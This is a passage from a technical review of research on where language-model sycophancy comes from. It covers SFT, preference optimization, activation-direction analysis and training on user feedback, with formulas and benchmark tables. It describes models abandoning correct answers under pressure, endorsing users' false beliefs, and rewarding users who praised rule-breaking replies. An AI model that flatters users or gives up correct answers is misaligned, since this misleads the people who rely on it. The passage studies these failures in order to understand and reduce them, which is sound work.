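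Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference optimization should have this effect. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually with PPO.) Suppose a user has stated a false belief. Let $A$ be 1 if a reply agrees with it and 0 if the reply corrects it. As the previous section explained, the ideal PPO model multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by $w=e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. The share of agreeing replies therefore changes by

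$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[A\,w]}{\mathbb{E}[w]}-\mathbb{E}[A]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A,w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}=\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

where the averages run over the starting model's replies, $p$ is the share that already agree, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting replies. Sycophancy rises if agreeing replies have the larger average weight.

Preference optimization can amplify a tendency to agree that remains after SFT, but it adds little sycophancy if the SFT model almost always corrects the user. For example, if agreeing replies have twice the weight of correcting ones, a model that starts with 30% agreeing replies will have 46% after training, while one that starts with 1% will have only 2%.

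Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common, and the effect grew with the number of replies. On the other prompts, choosing this way made agreement less common. Although correcting replies scored higher on average for most prompts, a PPO-trained model was still more sycophantic overall than the SFT model it started from.

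The reward model learns this tilt from raters. Under the usual statistical model of preferences, and with unlimited data, the tilt on a prompt has the same sign as

$$B=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{agreeing reply wins})}{P(\text{correcting reply wins})}\right]$$

averaged over pairs with one reply of each kind. Lopsided pairs count heavily in this average. If raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, $B$ is about −0.09, so the reward model favors correction even though the agreeing reply wins 54% of all comparisons. A few flagrant cases that nearly every rater rejects can outweigh a mild general taste for agreement.

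Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias toward agreement is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because raters then reward agreement with their own mistakes. They did not test this, but the same reasoning would apply to training on users' approval. OpenAI partly blamed such training for the flattering GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025.

More recent evidence suggests that the tilt in human preferences is modest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and votes from Chatbot Arena, the LMSYS website where users compared models. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied by dataset. The differences were often largest where agreement was appropriate, and preferring a reply that agrees with a correct user does no harm.

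### Testing every stage of training

Yang and colleagues used three models whose developers had published the intermediate checkpoints: OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B (which Ai2 trained from Llama 3.1 8B) and SmolLM3 3B from Hugging Face. They ran three tests on each checkpoint.

- SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer. The researchers asked 500 math and 500 medical questions. After each correct answer, the user argued for a particular wrong one, at four levels of pressure: a flat contradiction, a claim to be an expert, an argument, and a citation of an invented paper. Each challenge came in two forms, as a response to the model's answer and as a note in front of the question, asked afresh.
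- The opinion test, by Perez and colleagues, measures how often a model sides with the user. The user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions on philosophy, politics or language research is right. A model that ignored the user's beliefs would score about 50%.
- ELEPHANT measures "social" sycophancy in replies to requests for advice and to statements with questionable assumptions. It includes 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors asked whether they had behaved badly and heard from other users that they had. GPT-4o judges whether a reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance, or accepts the user's framing.

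| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimization | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
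| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT model's score was at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. Preference optimization raised the score in only four of them, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

The 92% figure is weak evidence because OLMo 3's base model, which had no chat training, already had 88% of the preference-trained model's score on the opinion test. The ratio is also calculated from zero, although a neutral score is 50%. Calculated from 50%, Tülu 3's SFT model had 83% of the preference-trained model's tilt towards the user. The changes from stage to stage are better evidence, and they support Yang and colleagues' main point that preference optimization had no consistent effect. The largest late increase, 11.7 points on OLMo 3's opinion score, came from the final stage of reinforcement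 learning, which uses no human preferences.

SFT raised the opinion scores of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. SmolLM3's score had already reached 96.1% in mid-training, an extra stage on reasoning data between pretraining and SFT, and SFT lowered it to 91.8%. The ELEPHANT scores rose much more during SFT, and did so in all three families. OLMo 3's base model validated the user's feelings in 26% of replies to advice questions, and the SFT model did so in 84%. Many of the base model's replies were incoherent, but it validated feelings in only 47% of the coherent ones. Human replies to the same questions validated feelings 19% of the time.

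Validation isn't always sycophantic in the sense used here, since comforting an upset person may be part of sound advice. The Reddit posts are better evidence of sycophancy because other users thought the author was in the wrong. OLMo 3's SFT model validated those authors 74% of the time, compared with 7% for human replies. DPO raised the rate to 88%, so preference optimization did make this problem worse in OLMo 3. DPO also made the model less direct with these authors but less willing to accept their account of events, and these changes don't show up in the average.

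After SFT, all three models had lower SycEval scores than their base models, but only because of the math questions, where they presumably became more confident in their arithmetic. In SmolLM3, the drop came from mid-training, which cut the score to 24.5% before SFT raised it to 53.4%. On medical questions, the rate rose between the base model and the SFT model in all three families: from 66% to 86% for SmolLM3, from 61% to 80% for Tülu 3, and from 84% to 87% for OLMo 3. SycEval also penalizes a model for accepting a citation it cannot check, which seems more like gullibility than flattery. Tülu 3's SFT model did not simply give in to everyone, since it corrected a wrong answer in 70% of cases when the user argued for the right one and abandoned a correct answer in 51%.

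### Finding a direction for sycophancy

These tests show when a model became sycophantic but not which data caused it. To identify that data, Yang and colleagues examined the models' internal activations. At each layer, a network represents every token as a long list of numbers, and a trait can correspond to a direction in the space of those lists.

The researchers took 450 items from the opinion test and paired each prompt $p_i$ with both possible answers: $c_+$, the letter that agrees with the user, and $c_-$, the letter that disagrees. If $\mathbf{a}(p,c)$ is the activation at the answer letter in a given layer, the sycophancy direction is the average difference, scaled to length 1:

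$$\mathbf{v}=\frac{1}{450}\sum_{i=1}^{450}\big[\mathbf{a}(p_i,c_+)-\mathbf{a}(p_i,c_-)\big],\qquad \hat{\mathbf{v}}=\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

The two prompts in a pair are identical, so the difference comes entirely from the answer. The agreeing answer was A in exactly half of the items, to keep the direction from encoding the answer's letter.

To check that the direction affects behavior, the researchers added it to the activations as the model ran:

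$$\mathbf{a}\leftarrow\mathbf{a}+\alpha\,\sigma\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical spread of activations along the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They chose the layer where this had the largest total effect on the model's choice between the two letters. They then tried it on 20 open-ended prompts from users with bad plans, weak work or false beliefs, such as a teacher who had told a class that blood is blue inside the body. A judge model rated the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. At $\alpha=3$, the average rose from 23.0 to 49.5 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu 3. For OLMo 3 it barely moved, from 27.2 to 28.0, although subtracting the direction lowered it to 16.2.

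To score a training example $x$, the researchers ran it through the finished model, averaged the activations over the tokens of the reply, and measured how far the average pointed along the direction:

$$s(x)=\big(\bar{\mathbf{a}}(x)-\boldsymbol{\mu}\big)\cdot\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average activation over all the training data sampled for that model, from pretraining onwards. A score of zero is therefore average for that data, and a negative score means only that the example is below average along the direction. In an invented example with two numbers instead of thousands, the reply's average activation is (3, 1), the overall average is (2, 2) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The difference is (1, −1), so the score is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

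### How real and synthetic sources score

The table gives the average scores of six SFT datasets. In the synthetic persona datasets, a model wrote each problem to suit a description of an invented person. Scores from different models aren't on the same scale, so they can be compared only within a column.

| SFT dataset | Who wrote it | Tülu 3 | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math for personas | Model wrote prompts and replies | +0.072 | +0.168 |
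| Python problems for personas | Model wrote prompts and replies | +0.047 | +0.164 |
| Harder math for personas | Model wrote prompts and replies | −0.016 | +0.065 |
| WildChat | Users wrote prompts, model wrote replies | +0.008 | +0.041 |
| No Robots | People wrote prompts and replies | −0.012 | Not used |
| OpenAssistant | People wrote prompts and replies | −0.020 | −0.016 |

Synthetic data scores highest, followed by WildChat and then conversations in which people wrote both sides. Human replies from Reddit score lower still. Yang and colleagues scored pairs of replies from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset that records which reply Reddit users preferred. The preferred replies averaged −0.142 for Tülu 3 and −0.155 for OLMo 3, well below even ordinary pretraining text.

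WildChat has a low average score but contains some extreme replies. In Tülu 3, 6.5% of the sampled WildChat replies scored above a threshold that only 2.5% of all the sampled data exceeded. The share for grade-school persona math was 4.8%, although its average score is nine times higher than WildChat's. A filter that removed whole datasets by their average score would therefore keep WildChat, including its most extreme replies. But 6.5% of the WildChat sample is only about 23 conversations, and WildChat's share in OLMo 3 was only 3.0%. Some of the extreme scores may also be artifacts, because very short answers can get extreme scores.

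Yang and colleagues also compared whole stages of training. Average scores were similar for SFT and preference data in SmolLM3, higher for SFT data in Tülu 3, and higher for preference data in OLMo 3. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT datasets. Counting repeated passes, SFT also used 43 times as many examples as preference optimization for SmolLM3, 17 times as many for OLMo 3, and 7 times as many for Tülu 3. The researchers argue that models therefore get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

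Counting examples this way is misleading because, as with stances, a trait has little effect when both replies in a preference pair share it. The relevant quantity is the preferred reply's sycophancy score minus the rejected reply's, which averaged +0.025 for SmolLM3, +0.020 for OLMo 3 and +0.021 for Tülu 3. All three are reliably above zero, so by Yang and colleagues' measure the preference data pushed every model towards sycophancy. Among the Reddit pairs, where people wrote the replies and other people chose between them, the difference was +0.006 to +0.010, and the preferred reply had the higher score in 52% of pairs.

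### Do the scores measure sycophancy?

Math exercises are, oddly, at the top of a list of sycophantic datasets. A typical high-scoring item asks how much Mr. Johnson will spend on entry fees and snacks if he takes his three children to the pool, and the reply explains what needs to be calculated. The prompt contains no opinion to agree with or work to praise.

Yang and colleagues observe that the high-scoring datasets tend to have named characters and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", while the low-scoring ones are drier. Their other Tülu 3 results suggest that personas don't explain the high scores, although they point out that many of the high-scoring datasets were written for personas. A set of grade-school problems without personas scores +0.069, almost as high as the persona version, while the harder persona problems score −0.016 and persona algebra −0.010. Friendly stories about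 shopping and swimming seem to raise the score with or without personas, so the direction probably tracks a warm, obliging tone as well as sycophancy.

This would also explain why human writers score low. Reddit replies are often blunt, and even the friendly ones don't sound like a chatbot. Yang and colleagues warn that differences in style affect the Reddit replies' absolute scores, and style must also affect the scores of No Robots and OpenAssistant to some extent.

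The direction also partly represents the word "agree". In 200 of the 300 held-out test items, the options were (A) Agree and (B) Disagree. Adding the direction made SmolLM3 more likely to answer "Agree" even when the user's stated beliefs called for "Disagree". Balancing the letters did not prevent this. The open-ended prompts don't reveal the problem because agreeing with the user is the sycophantic response to all of them.

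The ranking of datasets can also depend on which checkpoint is used for scoring. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with directions from the base models. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 for OLMo 3 and 0.66 for SmolLM3, but only 0.18 for Tülu 3, which is no better than chance. The Tülu 3 direction changes behavior but gives an unstable ranking. The OLMo 3 ranking is stable, but adding its direction hardly makes the model more sycophantic. Only SmolLM3 does reasonably well on both checks, and its SFT data includes no chat log to compare with the synthetic sets.

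Yang and colleagues did not fine-tune models on high- and low-scoring data, so even perfectly accurate scores would not show that a high-scoring dataset makes models sycophantic. They describe the scores as suggestive. The scores are too weak to support a claim that synthetic data is more sycophantic than chat logs.

A better direction might come from whole replies. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) adapted such a method from work by Chen and colleagues. They prompted a model to continue a story about a sycophantic character and then one about a character with the opposite trait. A judge model kept only coherent continuations that showed the intended trait. The "persona vector" is the difference between the average activations for the two sets. Because it comes from full sentences, it can't be an artifact of answer letters,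 though it could still reflect tone.

In OLMo 3, a usable vector for sycophancy appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints still made the finished chatbot more sycophantic. Pretraining text contains a lot of flattery, so a model can learn what flattery looks like before it is fine-tuned on chat logs or synthetic data. Fine-tuning on either probably changes how readily the model uses what it learned in pretraining.

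### Deferring to a claim and giving way in conversation

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that researchers disagree about the origin of sycophancy because they have been measuring two different behaviors. One is deferring to a claim in the prompt, as when a user writes "I think the answer is B" before asking the question. The other is giving way when a user objects to an answer the model has already given. Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test for both in 13 checkpoints from five model families, including OLMo 2 and Tülu 3.

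How often a model changes its answer depends on how sure it was as well as how much the user influenced it. To separate the two, Yao and colleagues read the model's probabilities for each answer letter. Let $\hat a$ be the answer it gives by itself and $x$ the wrong answer that the user suggests. The gap is the lead of $\hat a$ over $x$, and the push is how much of that lead the suggestion $s$ removes:

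$$\text{gap}_0=\log\frac{p(\hat a)}{p(x)},\qquad \text{push}=\text{gap}_0-\log\frac{p(\hat a\mid s)}{p(x\mid s)}$$

The model can switch to the suggested answer $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.60 to its own answer $\hat a$ and 0.20 to $x$, for a gap of 1.1. Another assigns them 0.96 and 0.01, for a gap of 4.6. A push of 2 makes $x$ overtake $\hat a$ in the first model but not in the second. Counting changed answers would make the second model look less sycophantic, although the user influenced both equally.

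Every base model showed deference to claims. Base models also ranked sources much as the finished chatbots did. For example, they gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is almost always wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons for each base model and its finished version on four datasets, and both versions gave more weight to the same source in 196 of 200 cases. Later training made the models two to twenty times firmer in their own answers, measured by the lead over the next-best option. As a result, they changed their answers less often, although claims influenced them no less.

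Not all of this is deference, because simply mentioning a letter makes a model more likely to write it. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" gives no evidence that B is correct, yet it had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

The tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged came mostly from later training. The researchers sorted each model's correct answers into five groups by firmness and replied with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models abandoned at most 20% of their answers in almost every group. The finished models abandoned more than half of their least firm answers and, depending on the model, between 6% and 52% of their firmest. The change had happened by the end of SFT. In Tülu 3, the tendency was strongest after SFT and DPO reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew with each stage.

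Models gave in even more often when the user named a wrong answer. When the user put "I think the answer is X" before the question, the chat-trained models adopted the wrong answer on 12 to 52% of the questions they could answer correctly. When the same sentence came after the model had answered, they adopted the wrong answer on 61 to 100%. The OLMo 2 chat models gave up all the answers they were most sure of. A model that changes its answer no matter how sure it was seems to be complying with the user. Qwen2.5's finished model gave up only about a quarter of the answers it was most sure of, so chat training doesn't necessarily have this effect.

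Yao and colleagues tested mostly 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in two-turn conversations and read only the first letter of each answer. They left OLMo 2's base model out of the conversation test because it stopped answering with a letter. Models that reason before answering might behave differently.

### How far the findings can be reconciled

As an earlier section described, Blank and colleagues showed that DPO can make a model much more sycophantic. This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, who used the same OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 checkpoints. The conflict mostly disappears when the challenges are divided into those that only object to the model's answer and those that name a wrong answer. The figures are the share of correct answers that the model abandoned.

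| Checkpoint | User only objects | User names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, after SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| OLMo 3, after DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| OLMo 3, final | 33.0% | 94.5% |
| Tülu 3, after SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tülu 3, after DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| Tülu 3, final | 5.3% | 65.7% |

When the user names an answer in a challenge, OLMo 3's SFT model gives in almost every time, so DPO can't raise the rate much. When the user objects without naming one, the SFT model gives in less often, and DPO more than doubles the rate. Which stage of OLMo 3's training appears responsible for the sycophancy therefore depends largely on the type of challenge. Yang and colleagues' SycEval challenges always name an answer. In Tülu 3, DPO reduced the rate for both types.

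The two models' preference data may explain the difference. Nearly half of OLMo 3's pairs match replies from Qwen3 32B with replies from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, which hardly ever gives way to a bare objection. Tülu 3's pairs came from a large pool of models, and a GPT model judged the replies. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 only on the part of its data that a GPT model had judged, it gave way to bare objections 21.1% of the time, compared with 31.6% when trained on the full mix.

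Sharma and colleagues' mechanism doesn't explain the increase in OLMo 3. Blank and colleagues used a judge model to look for agreement with the user's position throughout the preference data, and found it in 5.9% of preferred replies and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one of the two replies endorsed a false belief, that reply was preferred just 10.6% of the time. The model still learned to give way, even though the data favored correcting the user. No human had chosen between the Qwen replies either, because the larger model's reply in each pair was automatically counted as the better one. Preference optimization caused the increase, but the habit came from the models that wrote the replies rather than from human preferences.

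A side experiment supports the idea that sycophancy is more than one behavior. When Blank and colleagues told OLMo 3's SFT model that it yields to social pressure, the model abandoned correct answers 16 percentage points more often. Telling the model it was extremely sycophantic and always agreed with the user made almost no difference (0.8 points). A measure based on flattery or shared opinions could easily miss the tendency to abandon an answer.

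Shapira and colleagues' formula is compatible with most of this. SFT determines how often a model agrees to begin with, and preference optimization scales that rate up or down depending on what its data rewards. Their analysis doesn't cover the final stage, which raised OLMo 3's opinion score, and nobody has explained that increase.

Yao and colleagues can't say which part of SFT teaches models to give way in conversation. Chat logs are a plausible source. Users of a 2023 chatbot often had good reason to object, and a suitable reply was to apologize and correct the mistake. A model trained on many such exchanges might learn to change its answer whenever a user objects, even if the answer was right. Single-exchange datasets such as Alpaca contain no objections, so they can't teach this directly. But direct examples may not be necessary, since OLMo 3 became more likely to give way even though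 only 11 examples in its preference data involved a user correcting a fact. None of these studies compared one copy of a base model trained on a chat log with another trained on a synthetic dataset. The result would also depend heavily on the synthetic data, since developers can write it to reduce sycophancy. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), such data cut a small model's sycophancy rate from 24% to 1% on a 100-question test.

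Sycophancy learned from SFT data may still originate in preference optimization. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of this data came from commercial models that had already been through it. The replies in both datasets that Bhatia and colleagues compared also came from models that OpenAI had trained using human preferences. Self-Instruct is a rare exception because its replies came from the original GPT-3, which had no such training. It shares its seed tasks with Alpaca, so training separate copies of one base model on the two datasets would be an inexpensive way to look for sycophancy inherited from a preference-trained model, though the lower quality of GPT-3's replies would complicate the comparison.

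## Training on users' reactions to replies

A chat log also records how users reacted to the replies. Some users correct a mistake or rephrase their request, some say thanks, and some leave. Many chatbots also have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. SFT makes little use of these reactions. It trains the model to reproduce a reply whether the user praised it or complained, and it uses a complaint only as part of the prompt for the next reply. Synthetic instruction data usually has no reactions, because nobody received the replies.

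Users' reactions could therefore be an advantage of chat logs. But training on these reactions could also make a model more sycophantic than SFT already has, because people sometimes approve of replies that are bad for them.

### Turning a reaction into a training signal

A thumbs up or thumbs down labels one reply as good or bad. DPO can't use such labels directly because it needs two replies to the same prompt, and a user normally sees only one. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) can train a model on single labeled replies. Like DPO, it compares the model being trained with a frozen copy of the starting model. It makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. A developer can also train a reward model to predict the ratings and use it in reinforcement learning.

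WildChat contains no ratings, so researchers look for feedback in the user's next message. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labeled about 100 conversations by hand. They found feedback in 30 of 34 second messages in WildChat and 43 of 74 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and most of it was negative.

| What the user does | Possible training signal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
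| Clicks thumbs up or down | A label for KTO or a reward model | The click gives no reason |
| Thanks or praises the chatbot | A positive label | The user may be praising a reply that broke the rules |
| Rephrases the request | A negative label | The first request may have been unclear |
| Corrects the reply or asks for more | A negative label, or guidance for a better reply | The user may be wrong, or may want something most people don't |
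| Leaves | None from the text, though a company can track usage | The user may be satisfied or may have given up |

### Learning from the next message

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train on a user's next message without first classifying it as positive or negative. The method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), relies on a chatbot often being able to identify what was wrong with a reply once it has read the user's response. SDPO trains the model to reply from the start as it would have if it had already read that response.

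Each training example consists of the conversation so far $x$, the reply $y$, and the user's next message $o$.

1. The model computes how likely each token of $y$ is, given only $x$.
2. The training program adds $o$ to the prompt, with a note that it is a future message from the user and should guide the answer. The model computes the probabilities of the same tokens again, without writing a new reply.
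3. The program compares the two probabilities for each token $y_i$. If $p_i$ is the probability without $o$ and $q_i$ the probability with it, the comparison is

$$A_i=\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

4. It updates the model so that tokens with a positive $A_i$ become more likely when $o$ is absent, and tokens with a negative $A_i$ become less likely.

In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The chatbot answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they asked for yes or no only. If the comma after "YES" has a probability of 0.60 without the complaint in the model's context and 0.06 with it, the comma's $A_i$ is $\log 0.1$, or about −2.3, so training discourages the model from continuing after "YES". If the probability of "YES" itself rises from 0.80 to 0.88, its $A_i$ is about +0.1.

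Formally, SDPO minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}}(\theta)=\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\|\,\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,o,y_{<i})\big)$$

The bar means that each update treats the probabilities the model computes with $o$ as a fixed target. The KL term pulls the model towards those probabilities, whereas the KL term in PPO keeps the model near its starting point.

In practice, the researchers estimate the direction of each update from the tokens in the logged reply:

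$$\sum_i A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

SFT on the same reply would use this formula with $A_i=1$ for every token, so it could only reinforce what the chatbot wrote, while SDPO can also discourage it.

When the user's next message is unrelated to the reply, $A_i$ is close to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this with a user who asks for a status email and then for the product of 27 and 4. A model trained this way on WildChat might therefore not pick up GPT-3.5's neutrality on abortion unless users reacted to it, but the researchers did not measure stances.

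The method cannot learn from the last reply in a conversation, including the only reply in a single-exchange conversation, because no user reaction follows it. Some of these replies presumably solved the user's problem, so the training data may underrepresent the chatbot's successes.

### What training on WildChat achieved

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models and two OLMo 3 checkpoints on WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. The subset yielded about 14,000 usable conversations and 50,000 user reactions. For comparison, they trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random WildChat conversations.

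| Qwen3-8B's score | Before | After WildFeedback | After random WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (chat quality) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, math and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Training on conversations rich in feedback produces modest gains on every test. With random conversations, the gains are about half as large on the first two tests and mostly disappear on the others. Qwen3-4B improved the most on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but its math and coding score fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The OLMo 3 models barely changed.

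SFT on WildFeedback's logged replies had the opposite effect, lowering Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9 and its MMLU-Pro score from 58.1 to 51.2. This is a weak baseline because many of the replies came from GPT-3.5, which is worse than Qwen3-4B at many of these tasks, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. A developer today would more likely replace the old replies with new ones from a strong model, but the researchers did not compare SDPO with that approach.

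They also offer a theoretical argument that SDPO maximizes the user's hidden reward $r(x,y)$, meaning how much the user values the reply. Let $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ be the model's probabilities for the whole reply without and with the next message. Under idealized assumptions about users and models, the log ratio of the two, averaged over what the user might say next, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right]=r(x,y)-\log Z(x,y)$$

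But $Z$ depends on the reply. If a user values one reply more than another by an amount that doesn't depend on what they say next, $r$ and $\log Z$ rise equally and their difference stays the same. Under these assumptions, the left side measures how much the reply changes what the user is likely to say, and an infuriating reply can change that as much as an excellent one. The benchmark results are much better evidence for the method than this derivation.

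### Personalization and the risk of sycophancy

The same method can adapt a model to one person. Kleine Buening and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to simulate a user who wanted short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries, and trained Qwen3-4B on the simulated user's reactions. After 50 interactions, the simulated user preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 interactions, more than 95% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the trained model soon adapted to the new ones.

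Qwen3-8B learned to satisfy a simulated user who disliked "filler praise and sycophancy". But the user's profile covered only openings such as "Good question." and closings such as "I hope this helps!" It did not cover agreeing with a user's factual errors, and the judge was told to ignore factual correctness. A model could presumably also learn to add praise for a user who likes it.

The researchers did not run a sycophancy benchmark. Qwen3-8B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, stayed at about 36.5%, which suggests that the training did not broadly damage its accuracy.

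SDPO is still worrying because its target comes from the model's own response to the user's next message, so the target is only as good as the model's judgment. Suppose a chatbot gives a correct answer and the user wrongly insists on another. If the model tends to give in, it will assign the correct answer a lower probability after seeing the objection, and training will then lower that probability for all users, including those who never objected. As the previous section described, chat models often give in to a wrong suggestion that comes before their answer, and SDPO puts the user's next message in that position. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell helpful feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behavior.

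### How useful is the feedback?

Liu and colleagues tried simpler ways to learn from follow-ups. They used GPT-4o-mini to find praise and complaints in the logs, then trained Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B. One approach used KTO, treating praised replies as good and criticized ones as bad. The others used SFT on new replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote, sometimes with the user's complaint as input. The table shows the results with WildChat. WildBench consists of longer and harder requests from real users.

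| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New replies to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New replies written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

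Including the user's complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench, but both models did much worse on WildBench than when trained on new replies to random prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest that including the complaint teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, the model learns to answer the original request with a vegan recipe. That could lower scores on WildBench, where requests already state clearly what the user wants.

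Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read examples, they found users thanking the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of these users were trying to get around the chatbot's safety rules and praised it so that it would continue. Training on their approval would reward the model for breaking those rules.

Some of the noise came from errors in detecting feedback. On the hand-labeled conversations, GPT-4o-mini identified only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback.

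Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give a more favorable assessment in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took good answers to difficult questions and had a model insert an error, such as a reversed condition in code. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B then tried to improve the answers with different amounts of simulated feedback.

| Feedback given | Errors fixed, Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed, Qwen3-8B |
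|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Even feedback that stated only that something was wrong helped, and a thumbs down provides about as much information. With feedback from 1,000 real conversations, the share of replies that resolved the user's complaint rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B.

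Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that earlier research missed this benefit because it used models as judges. They looked at real conversations where only the reply written with feedback resolved the user's complaint. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred that reply in 34% of cases when Gemini 3 Flash wrote both replies, and in 54% when Qwen3-8B did. The judge tended to miss errors that the writing model couldn't fix without feedback, and it favored changes in style. If a model can't detect a fault, a user who points it out supplies information that synthetic data from that model would lack.

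The argument is convincing for the inserted errors, where the feedback was true by design. The real conversations are harder to interpret because "resolved" there means that the new reply did what the user asked, so a reply that gave in to a mistaken user would count as a success. The automatic labels also agreed poorly with a human check, with a kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). No one trained a model in this study. Judge bias may explain part of Liu and colleagues' disappointing results, but probably not all of them, because GPT-4 judged both of their benchmarks and scored the same models higher on one and lower on the other.

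Much feedback applies only to the person who gave it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify complaints, and it classified 47.9% as ones that would hold for anyone asking the same question. The rest could help personalize a chatbot but would teach a shared model one user's tastes. SDPO does not filter out such feedback. When a user asks for a more formal version of an email, SDPO makes the model write later work emails more formally too.

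### When approval is evidence of quality

How much a thumbs up reveals depends on how differently people rate good and bad replies. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{approval})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{approval})}=\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{approval}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{approval}\mid\text{bad})}$$

A programmer can run the chatbot's code before rating it. If 90% of working programs and 10% of broken ones get a thumbs up, approval is nine times as likely for a working program, so it turns even odds that the code works into odds of nine to one. (All numbers here are invented.) Someone who asks whether a friend's silence means anger usually has no such test. If good and bad answers both get approval 70% of the time, the rating gives no information about whether the answer was good. If 60% of sound answers and 80% of flattering but wrong ones get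 a thumbs up, approval makes it less likely that the answer was sound.

Users' corrections also vary in reliability. A user who pastes in an error message has evidence that the code failed, while one who writes "that's wrong" about a historical date may be misremembering. Users are the authority on tone, length and format, so the quality of a reply in these respects depends mostly on whether they like it.

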